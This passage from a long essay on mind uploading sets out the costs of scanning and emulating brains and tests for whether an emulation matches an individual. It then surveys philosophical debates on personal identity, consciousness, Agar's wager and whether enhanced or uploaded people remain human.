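At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.8 zettabytes (2.8 trillion gigabytes), or about 93 million 30-terabyte hard drives. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the number of drives to about 730,000. Once software had traced the neurons, researchers could delete most of the images, but they could not then go back for details they had missed.

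Scanning is slower than this suggests, because the microscopes have to photograph every slice. A microscope that recorded a billion voxels a second without stopping would need about 44,000 years to scan a human brain and 16 years to scan a mouse's. Scanning a human brain in ten years would require about 4,400 such microscopes, and technicians would have to cut and handle the slices without losing any that mattered.

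Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron and correcting the errors cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real cost with the same methods would be higher, because human neurons are larger and more branched than those of a baby fish. But the cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold since the worm map, and another fall of the same size would bring the total to about $52 billion.

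Running the model looks easier. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second per neuron, depending on whether the model treats each neuron as a single point or divides it into five compartments. They also allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. The table assumes that these figures also apply to human neurons and that a mouse has 70 million neurons.

| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
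|---|---|---|
| Images, uncompressed | 1 exabyte | 2,800 exabytes |
| Scanning with one microscope | 16 years | 44,000 years |
| Mapping at $100 a neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Calculations per second | 0.02–0.28 quadrillion | 26–340 quadrillion |
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |
| Chips with 288 gigabytes of memory | 4–8 | 4,500–9,000 |

Large AI data centres already have more chips than this, but the chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough to run the model at normal speed. At $40,000 each, the chips for one upload would cost at least $180 million. Unless hardware became much cheaper before anyone could scan a person, the first uploads would be far too expensive to undercut human workers in the way Hanson described. An emulation that also had to track chemical concentrations, as at level 6, would need still more computing power.

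All these estimates assume that the scan contains the information the model needs, which is the most doubtful part of the plan.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram that lists which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. Mineault points out that it does not give the exact strength of a synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Shiu's single constant was good enough for feeding reflexes but may not be for memories, which neuroscientists think the brain stores largely as differences in synaptic strength.

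Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread to many cells and can change how those cells respond for seconds or hours. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of such chemicals and receptors in the worm, but none of the worm models includes them. Eon's fly has hardly any internal state, so it responds to sugar much the same way whether or not it has just eaten.

A scan records the brain at one moment, but a living brain changes its connections as it learns. An emulation therefore needs the rules for these changes (plasticity) as well as the connections. Without those rules, an uploaded woman might remember her wedding but not a conversation she had an hour ago.

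The fly is a fairly easy case for brain emulation because wiring patterns are similar from fly to fly, and much of a fly's behaviour follows from wiring it doesn't have to learn. Learning shapes far more of what the mammalian cortex does. A model that uses average values for each type of neuron might therefore reproduce a typical fly but not a particular human being.

Better scans could supply some of the missing information. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses, and it can label particular proteins at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to combine such scans with recordings from living worms, fish and flies. If researchers learnt to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and proteins, they could apply the same rules to a human brain, where recording every neuron is probably impossible. This would be a major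 advance, since nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while detecting each individual signal.

The *eLife* reviewers were less sure that more measurement would be enough, because it is generally unclear which biological quantities matter. The worm is the best test case. If complete data on its 300 neurons didn't produce a convincing emulation, there would be little reason to expect that data on the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would.

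### Testing for a particular individual

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical member of the species from one that matches an individual. An individual emulation must be more similar to the original brain than to any other and must keep most of its memories and skills. They suggest that the owner of an emulated pet should be able to recognise it.

One way to test a virtual fly would be to turn it. A real fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Preserving Hope asks whether Eon's model showed this pattern. The pattern would be good evidence that a model works like a fly's brain inside, but it wouldn't identify an individual fly, because every healthy fly has the compass.

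Individual habits could help test whether an emulation captures a particular animal's brain. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and the preference lasts for days. Researchers could record the preferences of ten flies, scan their brains and ask a separate team to predict each fly's preference from its emulation alone. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Nobody appears to have run such a test. At $100 a neuron, mapping ten fly brains would cost about $140 million, so the test may have to wait for cheaper methods.

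One could test an emulation of a human on private memories. Before the scan, a volunteer might write 100 questions about his life that nobody else could answer, each with four possible answers, and seal them. A guesser would get about 25 right. The volunteer should answer the questions again after a few months, since people forget and change their minds. If he then scored 95, the emulation should score about the same. A language model trained on his letters and messages should take the test too, to show how well a good imitation could score without a scan of his brain.

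The questions would have to cover skills and preferences as well as facts, and the test would have to last long enough to show whether the upload could learn. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and success criteria of this kind. An upload that passed would have the volunteer's memories and character, but so would a second copy made from the same scan, and they could hardly both be him.

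## Thought experiments on whether the person survives

If two uploads were made from the same scan of a person, no test of memory or character could show which of them, if either, was that person. Better scanners wouldn't help, because the question concerns numerical identity, meaning whether an upload and the original are one and the same person. Philosophers approach it by supposing that the technology works perfectly and asking what would happen to the person.

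### Theories of what keeps a person in existence

In 1694, John Locke gave a psychological answer, that a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions. He imagined a prince's soul, with all its memories of being a prince, entering the body of a cobbler. Locke thought everyone would see that the result was the same person as the prince.

In 1785, Thomas Reid challenged the idea that memory makes someone the same person over time. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and eventually becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers only capturing the flag. On the memory theory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible. Later philosophers, including Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), therefore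 turned to psychological continuity, which requires each stage of a person's life to be directly connected only to the next.

Others think people are animals. Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that anyone who looks in a mirror sees an animal their own size. An animal goes on existing as long as its life continues, whatever happens to its memories. Olson adds that no material thing can travel as pure information. A telegraph could transmit a complete description of a dog, but the dog would stay where it was. A brain scan may kill the animal or leave it unharmed, but it doesn't move the animal into a computer.

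Suppose surgeons move a woman's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another body. Someone with her memories wakes up there, while her old body lies breathing in the next room. If people are animals, the woman is the one in the next room. Many philosophers find that incredible and conclude that a person goes where the thinking part of the brain goes. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls a theory of this kind arguably the standard view. It holds that a person survives as long as the same physical organ keeps supporting their mental life.

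Parfit came to believe that identity matters less than people suppose. He argued that we have reason to want there to be a future person with the right psychological links to us, whether or not that person is numerically the same as us. He called these links relation R.

The table shows how the four views apply to the five cases, from the selected embryo to the trained AI, assuming that artificial brains and uploads are conscious.

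| Case | Psychological continuity | People are animals | People are brains | Parfit's relation R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child from a selected embryo | Continues no earlier person | Same animal as the embryo | Continues no earlier person | No earlier mind to link to |
| Adult with an implant | Survives | Survives | Survives | Holds |
| Neurons replaced one at a time | Survives | Survives while the body lives | Disputed | Holds |
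| Scanned copy, original destroyed | Survives, if there is only one copy | Dies | Dies | Holds |
| AI trained on human writing | Continues nobody | Continues nobody | Continues nobody | Does not hold |

### From Moravec's surgeon to the instant upload

Moravec described the best-known replacement case in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It measures the top layer of brain tissue and writes a program that reproduces the layer's behaviour. The patient has a button that switches between the tissue and the program. Once he can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next one. Eventually the skull is empty. The old body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient finds himself in a new one.

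On Olson's view, the patient dies with his body. If the artificial parts had stayed inside a living body, he might have survived, because an animal with an artificial brain might be just as alive as one with an artificial heart.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a paper of 2010, turns this kind of story into an argument for survival. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, and after 100 months nothing biological is left of it. The argument has two premises:

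1. After each month's operation, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, the person at the end is the same person as the original Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that one of the operations killed Dave. Chalmers can then divide that operation into smaller ones until they have to say that replacing a single neuron killed him. But neurons die in everyone's brain, so on this view we might all be at risk of dying without noticing.

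An opponent can reply that the argument has the same form as the faulty argument about a heap of sand. Removing one grain always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves none. Perhaps Dave survives each month a little less than completely and is gone by the end. Chalmers allows that this is possible but sees no reason to believe it. The brain also normally replaces its matter over the years, and nobody thinks this gradually kills people.

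Chalmers then imagines the process going faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit is an instant upload, which destroys the whole brain at once. Chalmers is less confident in this last step, because nothing is left of the old system to carry Dave's consciousness over to the new one. He says he would happily undergo a gradual upload but would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan.

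Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think the hesitation is a mistake. They imagine that both procedures produce the same machine, down to the last atom, and ask whether distance or speed could affect survival. A scanned copy may start in another building, but an artificial neuron also sits a tiny distance from the cell it replaces, and it would be arbitrary to say that people survive being moved a millimetre but not a metre. Replacing a whole brain at 1,000 neurons a second takes about 1,000 days, and no faster rate looks like the one at which the patient begins to die. Wiley and Koene conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does.

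Weber disagrees, because differences too small to matter individually can add up to one that does. A car that gets a new part every few months is still the same car after twenty years. But if a garage scraps every part in one afternoon and assembles the same model from new ones, the result is a different car.

Weber argues that a lasting object helps to cause its own later states. A rock is round today largely because it was round yesterday. A new part also takes time to become one of the object's old parts. Suppose an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three hours. If one part is replaced an hour, 97 parts are old at any time after the first three hours. At ten an hour, 70 are. At 50 an hour, every part is new after two hours, so no old parts are left to shape what the object does next. He therefore thinks that a slow upload changes the material of one lasting organ,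 while an instant upload or a scan ends one organ and starts another.

This makes it reasonable to accept gradual replacement and refuse the scanner, a combination that Olson doubted anyone held. But the argument depends heavily on the three hours. An artificial neuron works from the first moment, and it isn't clear what else has to happen before it counts as an old part. Weber also accepts that at some speeds of replacement there may be no definite answer about whether the patient survives. That is much harder to accept for someone about to have the operation than it is when the question is about a car.

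### The objections of Corabi, Schneider and Piccinini

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider (2012) doubt that anyone could survive either procedure. Chalmers answers them in detail in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics. One of their objections is that a destructive scan would let a person be in Australia at one moment and in the United States the next without passing through anywhere in between, and material objects don't move like that. Chalmers replies that some objects do, such as a university that moves to another town by decree or a database that disappears from one computer and reappears on another.

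These examples may not help much, because a university is where its governors and the law say it is, while most people believe that no decree could settle where they themselves are. But the objection still needs a reason why people can't jump when universities can. Corabi and Schneider can't say that people are more fundamental than other objects, because they intend their argument to work even if people are entirely physical.

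They raise the same objection to gradual uploading, that at some dramatic moment the computer assembles the data and a new being comes into existence. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the process. The brain goes from 100 per cent biological to 99 per cent, then 98, and a complete working mind is present throughout.

Another of their objections is that surgeons could gradually upload one patient to two places, so if the process transferred consciousness, one person would become two. Chalmers answers that each new part has to exchange signals with what remains of the brain. A spare copy that only receives signals is a backup, but two copies that both send signals form one system with the brain. If surgeons separated the copies into two independent minds, the result would be puzzling, but no more so than dividing a living brain.

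In *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, Piccinini (2021) finds it implausible that anyone can build a realistic simulation of a human brain, or that such a simulation would have a conscious mind like the original's. He also thinks the original mind would not survive through the simulation. Evidence could change his judgement about whether a simulation can be built, and a convincing emulation of the worm would be a start. But even a perfect emulation of a human would have no bearing on whether the original mind survives.

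### When the original is still alive

Suppose the scan does no damage. Chalmers calls the man who gets up from the scanner BioDave and the upload DigiDave. BioDave still has Dave's body, and most people would say he still owns Dave's house and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this reasoning, a destructive scan kills the patient and leaves a copy.

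The psychological theory has more trouble with a case in which the original is destroyed and two uploads are made. Both uploads have the same memories and got them in the same way, so if one is Dave, the other must be too. They would then be the same person, but they aren't, since one can be asleep while the other is awake. So one person can be psychologically continuous with two later people but can't be numerically identical to both.

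Supporters usually revise the theory by adding that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Dave would then survive one upload but not two, although the second computer has no effect on the first. Taken strictly, the rule also means that a harmless scan ends Dave's existence as soon as DigiDave wakes up, because two people are then continuous with him. Olson remarks that Martians could be scanning his brain right now, and that he might then stop existing mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

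A more flexible rule is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. If the scan is harmless, Dave's closest continuer is BioDave, who has his body as well as his memories. But suppose the scanner destroys Dave's brain at noon and DigiDave starts running a minute later. DigiDave is then the closest continuer, so Dave survives as DigiDave. If a fault delays the destruction until 12.02, BioDave still exists when DigiDave starts, so DigiDave is someone else and Dave dies at 12.02. Dave's survival would then depend on a fault in another room that makes no difference to DigiDave.

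Olson has another puzzle about the difference between a person and a copy. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question Wittgenstein about his work without making the man himself suffer, so it plans to create a psychological replica from an old brain scan. The Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract visitors. Both load the same data into the same kind of computer. If uploading transfers the person, the Austrians succeed, but the British have also brought back the real Wittgenstein, which they wanted to avoid.

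Olson admits that neither puzzle is specific to uploading. Both also apply to a *Star Trek* transporter, which builds a body out of new atoms. They are hard to construct for a gradual upload, where each new part has to work with the rest of one brain.

### Replies that let a person branch

Parfit drew his conclusion from an imagined case in which surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a new body, and either half could support his whole mental life. Surgeons sometimes do remove half the brain of a patient with severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. If only the left transplant worked, the man would survive. If both work, he can't be identical to both of the people who wake up, but it is hard to believe that this is as bad for him as death, since the left half does just as well as before. Parfit concluded that the man has everything that matters in survival even though he is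 identical to neither.

Someone who accepts this can say without contradiction that Dave has two successors. They still have to decide who gets his house, who is married to his wife and who goes to prison for what he did.

Michael Cerullo (2015) goes further in *Uploading and Branching Identity*, arguing that consciousness continues wherever the psychological structure continues, so after a harmless scan Dave carries on as both BioDave and DigiDave. This view avoids the arbitrary rules about copies. But BioDave and DigiDave are distinct from each other, so the relation each has to Dave can't be numerical identity in the usual sense.

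The philosopher David Lewis (1976) kept ordinary identity by treating people as objects that extend through time, with earlier and later stages, much as a railway line extends through space. Two lines can share a stretch of track before they separate. On this account, BioDave and DigiDave are two people who shared all their stages until the scan. It also implies that if Dave had a hundred uploads made without losing his brain, 101 people had shared his body before the scan.

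In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker (2011) used the distinction between types and tokens. The novel *Moby-Dick* is a type and each of its millions of copies is a token, so burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel. Walker accepted that uploading a person loses the token but argued that it keeps the type, and that this may be worth the loss.

Olson objects to the stronger claim that a person is a pattern, because people change, as when they fall asleep or change their minds, and patterns never do. Rearranging a square of chairs into a circle replaces one pattern with another and leaves the pattern "square" as it was. This objection has less force against Walker's version, because he doesn't deny that a particular thinker is lost. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* also treats counting minds as the real difficulty for uploading, since if a mind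 is only a formal pattern, it is unclear what makes two running copies two minds.

All these replies depend on whether people should care about their copies as they care about themselves. Olson imagines kidnappers who scan him harmlessly and then let him choose whether they torture the man with his body or the upload. If uploading preserved everything that matters, a selfish man would be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the upload, and he thinks most people would agree. But he isn't sure that this reaction is right. Before the scan, the upload is exactly as close to him psychologically as the man with his body is, and because he has only ever had one body, he may be a poor judge of a case where he would have two.

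### Whether an upload would feel anything

All this assumes that the upload has a mind. *Replication Ethics* (2017) treats whether an emulation would be conscious as a separate question from whether it would be the same person. If DigiDave has no conscious experience, how well he remembers Dave's wedding hardly matters.

Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which the brain of a man called Dave is gradually replaced. The new parts send the same signals as the old ones, so Dave goes on talking as before and says that nothing has changed. His experience could vanish at a single step, fade slowly or stay as it was. If it vanished, replacing one neuron, or a small piece of one, would take him from a full mental life to none. If it faded, Dave would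 at some point see dull greys and sincerely report bright red, although his reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he thinks Dave would remain fully conscious.

The argument shows that fading would be strange, but not that it's impossible. On biological views, consciousness depends on something about living tissue. John Searle compared brain simulations to simulated storms, which don't make anything wet. Chalmers answers that a simulated computer does compute, so the question is whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing. Someone who holds a biological view can also accept that Dave would notice nothing. The engineers designed the parts to keep his speech the same, so his speech isn't evidence of what he feels.

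Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi measures this with a quantity called phi. The circuits in an ordinary computer influence one another in a very different pattern from the neurons they simulate, so a perfect emulation of a brain could run on a machine with almost no phi. A device made of artificial neurons, physically connected like a brain, could have as much phi as the original brain.

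If this is right, a patient with artificial neurons might stay fully conscious, while Moravec's patient, whose mind ends up as a program, would gradually lose all experience while still talking to the surgeon. Wiley and Koene avoid the problem by assuming that both procedures build the same physical network, but the cheapest uploads would probably be software. The theory has many critics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that it implies a large enough grid of very simple logic gates is more conscious than a human being. He rejected the theory for this reason, while Tononi accepted the implication.

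Wang, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, also ties consciousness to particular hardware. "Mortal computation" is computing that can't be separated from the physical system that does it, and so ends when that system does. In Wang's dilemma, the upload's survival is worthless if it isn't conscious, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The second half assumes that a person can't outlast a particular physical system, which psychological theorists deny.

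### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nick Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that doubt alone is a good reason to refuse destructive uploading. His argument resembles Pascal's wager about God. Even someone who thinks computers can probably be conscious should admit that they might not be. If that person uploads and is wrong, they die, but if they decline, they go on living.

*Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a discussion of the wager, notes that nobody has the figures for a proper calculation. Agar tries to do without them by ranking the outcomes. He argues that death is much worse than living on, while a successful upload is not much better than staying biological and may be worse. He expects a society that can upload people to have other ways of extending and improving their lives.

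Whether uploading is worth the risk depends heavily on this ranking. If we measure each outcome in years of good life and count a failed upload as zero, uploading has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is greater than the years gained by not uploading divided by the years gained from a successful upload.

| Person | Value of staying | Value of a successful upload | Chance of success needed |
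|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, little to gain | 100 | 110 | 91% |
| Healthy, a great deal to gain | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Dying, with a year left | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The wager is good advice for the first person but not for the dying patient, who may reasonably try something that will probably fail. It also wouldn't reassure someone in Hanson's economy who had no savings and had to compete with uploads for work, because staying biological might be worth much less to them than 100 good years.

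A person survives uploading only if the upload is conscious and is also the same person. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the upload will be conscious, and a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload will be her, should put her chance of survival at 40 per cent. Followers of Parfit would disagree with this calculation, because they don't count a conscious successor who isn't her as a complete loss.

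Gradual uploading may not avoid the wager. A cautious patient could replace a small part of her brain at a time and stop if anything seemed wrong, which would protect her from faulty engineering. But if experience can fade without affecting what a person says and believes, she would report that all was well and continue.

### Changing a mind without moving it

A person might also cease to exist while their body stays alive. Suppose a treatment makes a woman far more intelligent and, within a week, replaces most of her memories, values and interests. If people are animals, she certainly survives, because the same animal is alive. On the brain view, she probably survives too, because the same brain has supported her mental life throughout.

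On the psychological view, whether the woman survives depends on how quickly she changes. Parfit required that from one day to the next a person keep at least half of the direct psychological connections that people normally keep. Suppose a slow treatment removes 1 per cent of her remaining connections to her old self every day. She passes Parfit's test each day, so the chain never breaks, but after a year less than 3 per cent of the connections are left. If a faster treatment made the same changes overnight, she would fail the test, and the person who woke up would be someone else. Parfit thought direct connections more important than an unbroken chain, so on his view she would also lose most of what matters under the slow treatment.

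Enhancements that add to a mind threaten a person's survival less than those that replace what was there. If the woman kept all her memories and gained a thousand times as many new ones, every old connection would still hold. But her old life might influence what she did as little as a single holiday influences most people. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at each stage.

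The bioethicist David DeGrazia, in *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), argued that most worries about enhancement and identity confuse two ideas. Numerical identity concerns whether the same individual still exists, and DeGrazia thought this was a matter of biology, so drugs and implants don't threaten it. Narrative identity is a person's own sense of who they are, including the story they tell about their life and the values and relationships they consider central to it. A husband who says after his wife's treatment that she isn't the woman he married is talking about narrative identity, because he doesn't think she has died.

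DeGrazia didn't regard a change in narrative identity as bad in itself. People rewrite their stories when they emigrate or have children, and a change that someone chooses in line with her own values can be a way of creating herself. This argument works well for a shy man who takes a drug because he has always wanted to be more outgoing. It is less convincing when the treatment also alters the person's values. The enhanced woman may be delighted that she no longer cares about her old friends, but the treatment also produced that delight. She could reasonably have refused it, even if she was certain she would survive.

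### How far intuitions can be trusted

In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams told one story in two ways. In the first version, a machine gives each of two people the other's memories and character, and an experimenter then tortures one of the bodies. Most people, if asked beforehand to choose selfishly which body he tortures, would pick the one they seem to have left. In the second version, the experimenter tells a person that he will torture him tomorrow, but will first replace the person's memories with someone else's. Most people would find this no comfort. But the second version describes what happens to one of the two people in the first, so at least one of these reactions must be mistaken.

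Reactions to uploading may be no more reliable. *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) observes that people rarely change one another's minds about it, because each side takes every case as support for what it already believed. The imagined cases also assume things that no one can guarantee, such as artificial neurons that match the originals perfectly. A person who would survive Moravec's surgery might not survive an upload that lost the strengths of half her synapses.

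Thought experiments are much better at showing that beliefs conflict than at showing which one is false. The case of the two uploads shows, without relying on how people feel about it, that nobody can consistently hold that psychological continuity is enough for identity, that it can lead to two people, and that one person can't be two. Parfit and Olson both gave up the first belief, for different reasons, while Lewis denied that there was only one person to begin with.

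Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that there is no deep fact about whether a person survives. A person today may be related in many ways to various people tomorrow, with nothing to mark one of these relations as real survival. In that case, uploading might be as good or as bad as an ordinary night's sleep, and the only difference would be how much people care. He suspects that if people came to care about their uploads as they now care about their future biological selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

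He also predicts that once friends and relatives had gone through gradual uploading and behaved normally, hardly anyone would still doubt that they had survived. He may well be right, but their behaviour would prove very little, because a faithful emulation would repeat the opinion its original held before the scan. One expert in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, says that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic. An emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be distressed to learn what it was.

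## Whether enhanced and uploaded people are still human

Whether someone is still human after uploading is a separate question from whether she is still the same person. A woman could survive uploading and no longer be human. If people are animals, as Olson thinks, she could instead die in the scanner and leave behind a mind with every human trait except a body. Whether the upload is human depends on what people mean by "human".

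### Four meanings tested on five cases

Biologists use the word "human" for a species. People who talk about human nature mean the ways of thinking and feeling that are typical of humans. Someone can also be human by culture and upbringing, because other humans raised her and taught her what they knew. In politics, people often call someone human to claim moral status for them. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, writes that the most serious political fights in American history were over who counted as "fully human". For example, women had no right to vote for most of that history, although they had always belonged to the species.

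| Case | Species | Typical human traits | Culture and upbringing | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child from a selected or edited embryo | Yes | Yes, unless the edits are extreme | Yes | Yes |
| Adult with an implant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons replaced one at a time | Yes, while the body lives | Yes, at least in behaviour | Yes | Yes, if still conscious |
| Scanned copy running as an upload | No | Mental traits only | Yes, through the original's childhood | Yes, if conscious |
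| AI trained on human writing | No | Some, at least in imitation | Culture but no upbringing | Unknown |

The best-known definition of a species comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1942 described it as a group of populations that can breed with one another but not with other groups. The definition applies to populations rather than individuals, so a man who can't have children is still human. A genetically edited child would also count as human, because she has human parents and could have children with unedited people. Even a thousand edits would be few compared with natural variation. The 1000 Genomes Project found in 2015 that a typical person's DNA differs from the standard reference genome at four to five million places.

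Genetic engineers could deliberately create a barrier to interbreeding, for example by adding a chromosome that made the children of modified and unmodified parents infertile. The biologist Lee Silver imagined in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that rich families who modified their children for generations would become a separate species. By Mayr's definition they would no longer be human, even if they thought and felt just as we do.

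Other biologists define a species by lineage, as one branch of the tree of life. This can give a different result from the definition based on interbreeding. Hungarian Conservative's *(Post)Humanism* notes that people today have inherited about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so the two groups had fertile children together, yet biologists still usually classify them as separate species. An edited child belongs to the human branch because it is born to human parents. An upload meets neither definition, because it has no cells, cannot breed and came from a scan.

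Membership of the human species is a poor guide to what people fear losing. A patient whose neurons have all been replaced with artificial ones can still father a child, so he still belongs to the species, but an upload with exactly the same thoughts does not.

The upload has a stronger claim to be human on cultural grounds, because it remembers, or seems to remember, a childhood among humans. A trained AI has a weaker claim. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), the podcaster Joseph Walker suggests to Fukuyama that AIs will be our descendants "in a cultural sense". They do learn languages, stories and arguments from people, but nobody raised them, and they have no human ancestors or bodies. If an AI had feelings, they would give it moral status, as a dog's do, and calling it human would not add to that status.

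Upbringing alone isn't enough to make someone human either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to obey spoken commands but never learned to speak, and the experiment ended after nine months. An AI is nearly the opposite case, since it has mastered language without being raised as a child.

### Fukuyama's Factor X and posthuman dignity

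In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on something all humans share beneath their differences in class, looks or talent, which he called Factor X. A review in The Christian Century lists its parts as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Fukuyama thought Factor X lay in the way these parts combine in a human being, and that no single one was enough. He feared that if biotechnology changed that whole in some people but not in others, equal rights would lose their basis. An interview in Christianity Today describes the danger on a larger scale, with humanity splitting into different genetic types.

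Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes two senses of "dignity". One is moral status, in particular an inalienable right to basic respect. The other is excellence or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. Bostrom thinks posthumans could have dignity in both senses and might surpass us in the second. In his view, dignity depends on "what we are and what we have the potential to become", not on ancestry. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman because of our cities, telephones and long lives, yet we have kept our moral status.

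Fukuyama also worries about the people who stay as they are. Bostrom answers that respect is not a fixed quantity. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without having to lower anyone else's.

The history of women and non-white people gaining equal rights supports Bostrom less than it seems to, because they could show that claims about their inferior reasoning were false. If enhanced people really did reason far better than everyone else, the unenhanced couldn't use that argument. They would need a reason for equal rights that didn't depend on equal ability, which is what Fukuyama was looking for.

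Fukuyama's Factor X doesn't clearly separate humans from uploads. If each individual must have the traits that make it up, a newborn baby lacks Factor X, because it has no language and makes no moral choices, while a conscious upload has it. If belonging to a species that typically has those traits is enough, the baby qualifies, but it is hard to see why an upload that can reason, speak and love should count for less. Fukuyama defined human nature as what is typical of the species and arises from genes, so he could exclude the upload because it has no genes. He would then have to explain why genes matter so much once the traits they produced exist without them.

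Fukuyama's answers to Walker make the difficulty worse. Asked whether Neanderthals would have had rights, he admitted that this "poses a real problem". He would protect them from pain and from losing their babies, but if their minds never developed beyond that of a seven-year-old, he saw a strong case against letting them vote. He also expected people to discover that many animals come close to having parts of Factor X. If Factor X comes in degrees, it seems to justify different classes of rights, which is the outcome he fears. He thought most people would find that AI lacked consciousness and real emotion, and said he had no idea how anyone could tell whether a machine had them.

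The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared that a genetically edited child who knew that others had programmed her traits might feel less free and might not regard herself as the equal of those who designed her. Bostrom replies that she has as much choice in her life as if chance had picked her genes, and perhaps more if the edits made her healthier. He recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived by IVF would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned of their origin. The comparison is imperfect because the parents of those children did not choose their talents. A girl whose parents paid for musical ability may feel a pressure to practise that the first IVF children never felt.

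### Doubts that there is a fixed human nature

Fukuyama himself raises the objection that humans are still evolving after millions of years, so they may have no fixed characteristics except a general ability to choose what to be.

The philosopher of biology David Hull developed an objection of this kind in *On Human Nature* (1986). He argued that a species is a lineage connected by descent, and that its members needn't share any essence. Natural selection requires them to vary. Even if all humans shared a trait that no other animal had, this would be a temporary result of evolution, and a later generation without it would still belong to the lineage. Only about a third of adults can digest milk well, for example, and they are no more or less human than the rest.

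A defender of human nature can describe what is typical of humans without claiming that they all share an essence. Doctors know what a typical heart does without believing that every heart does it, and most people love their children and fear death. But Tim Lewens, another philosopher of biology, argued in 2012 that a notion of human nature that biologists could accept would be too permissive to support moral conclusions. It would cover whatever humans tend to be like, including their cruelty.

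The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that human nature contains both good and bad, so someone who objects to a change has to explain what valuable thing it would destroy. Once they have done that, appealing to human nature adds little. Suppose a drug made parents indifferent to their children. The loss of love is a sufficient objection, and it would be just as strong if parental love were a recent invention.

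Leon Kass thinks supporters of enhancement give too little weight to what nature has provided. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he writes that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and a readiness to commit murder, and that people are wise to refuse them.

Fukuyama's better reply is that the good and the bad may be inseparable. In his 2004 essay he argues that people who were never violent couldn't defend themselves, that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that changing one trait would therefore change others in ways nobody could predict. In These Times' *All Too Human* argues that if the genome is so complex and fragile, genetic engineering won't get very far with traits such as memory or competitiveness, and there is little to fear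 from a race of superior people.

That response removes only part of the danger, because parents might still buy modifications that worked badly, and the harm could pass to their grandchildren. The response also applies only to biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* observes that writers on the ethics of enhancement focus overwhelmingly on biological changes to bodies and brains. The designers of an upload could save a copy, alter it and go back to the original if they disliked the result. If anyone can separate jealousy from love, they could do it by this kind of trial and error, though each failed trial might be a person.

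### Agar on what radical enhancement would leave behind

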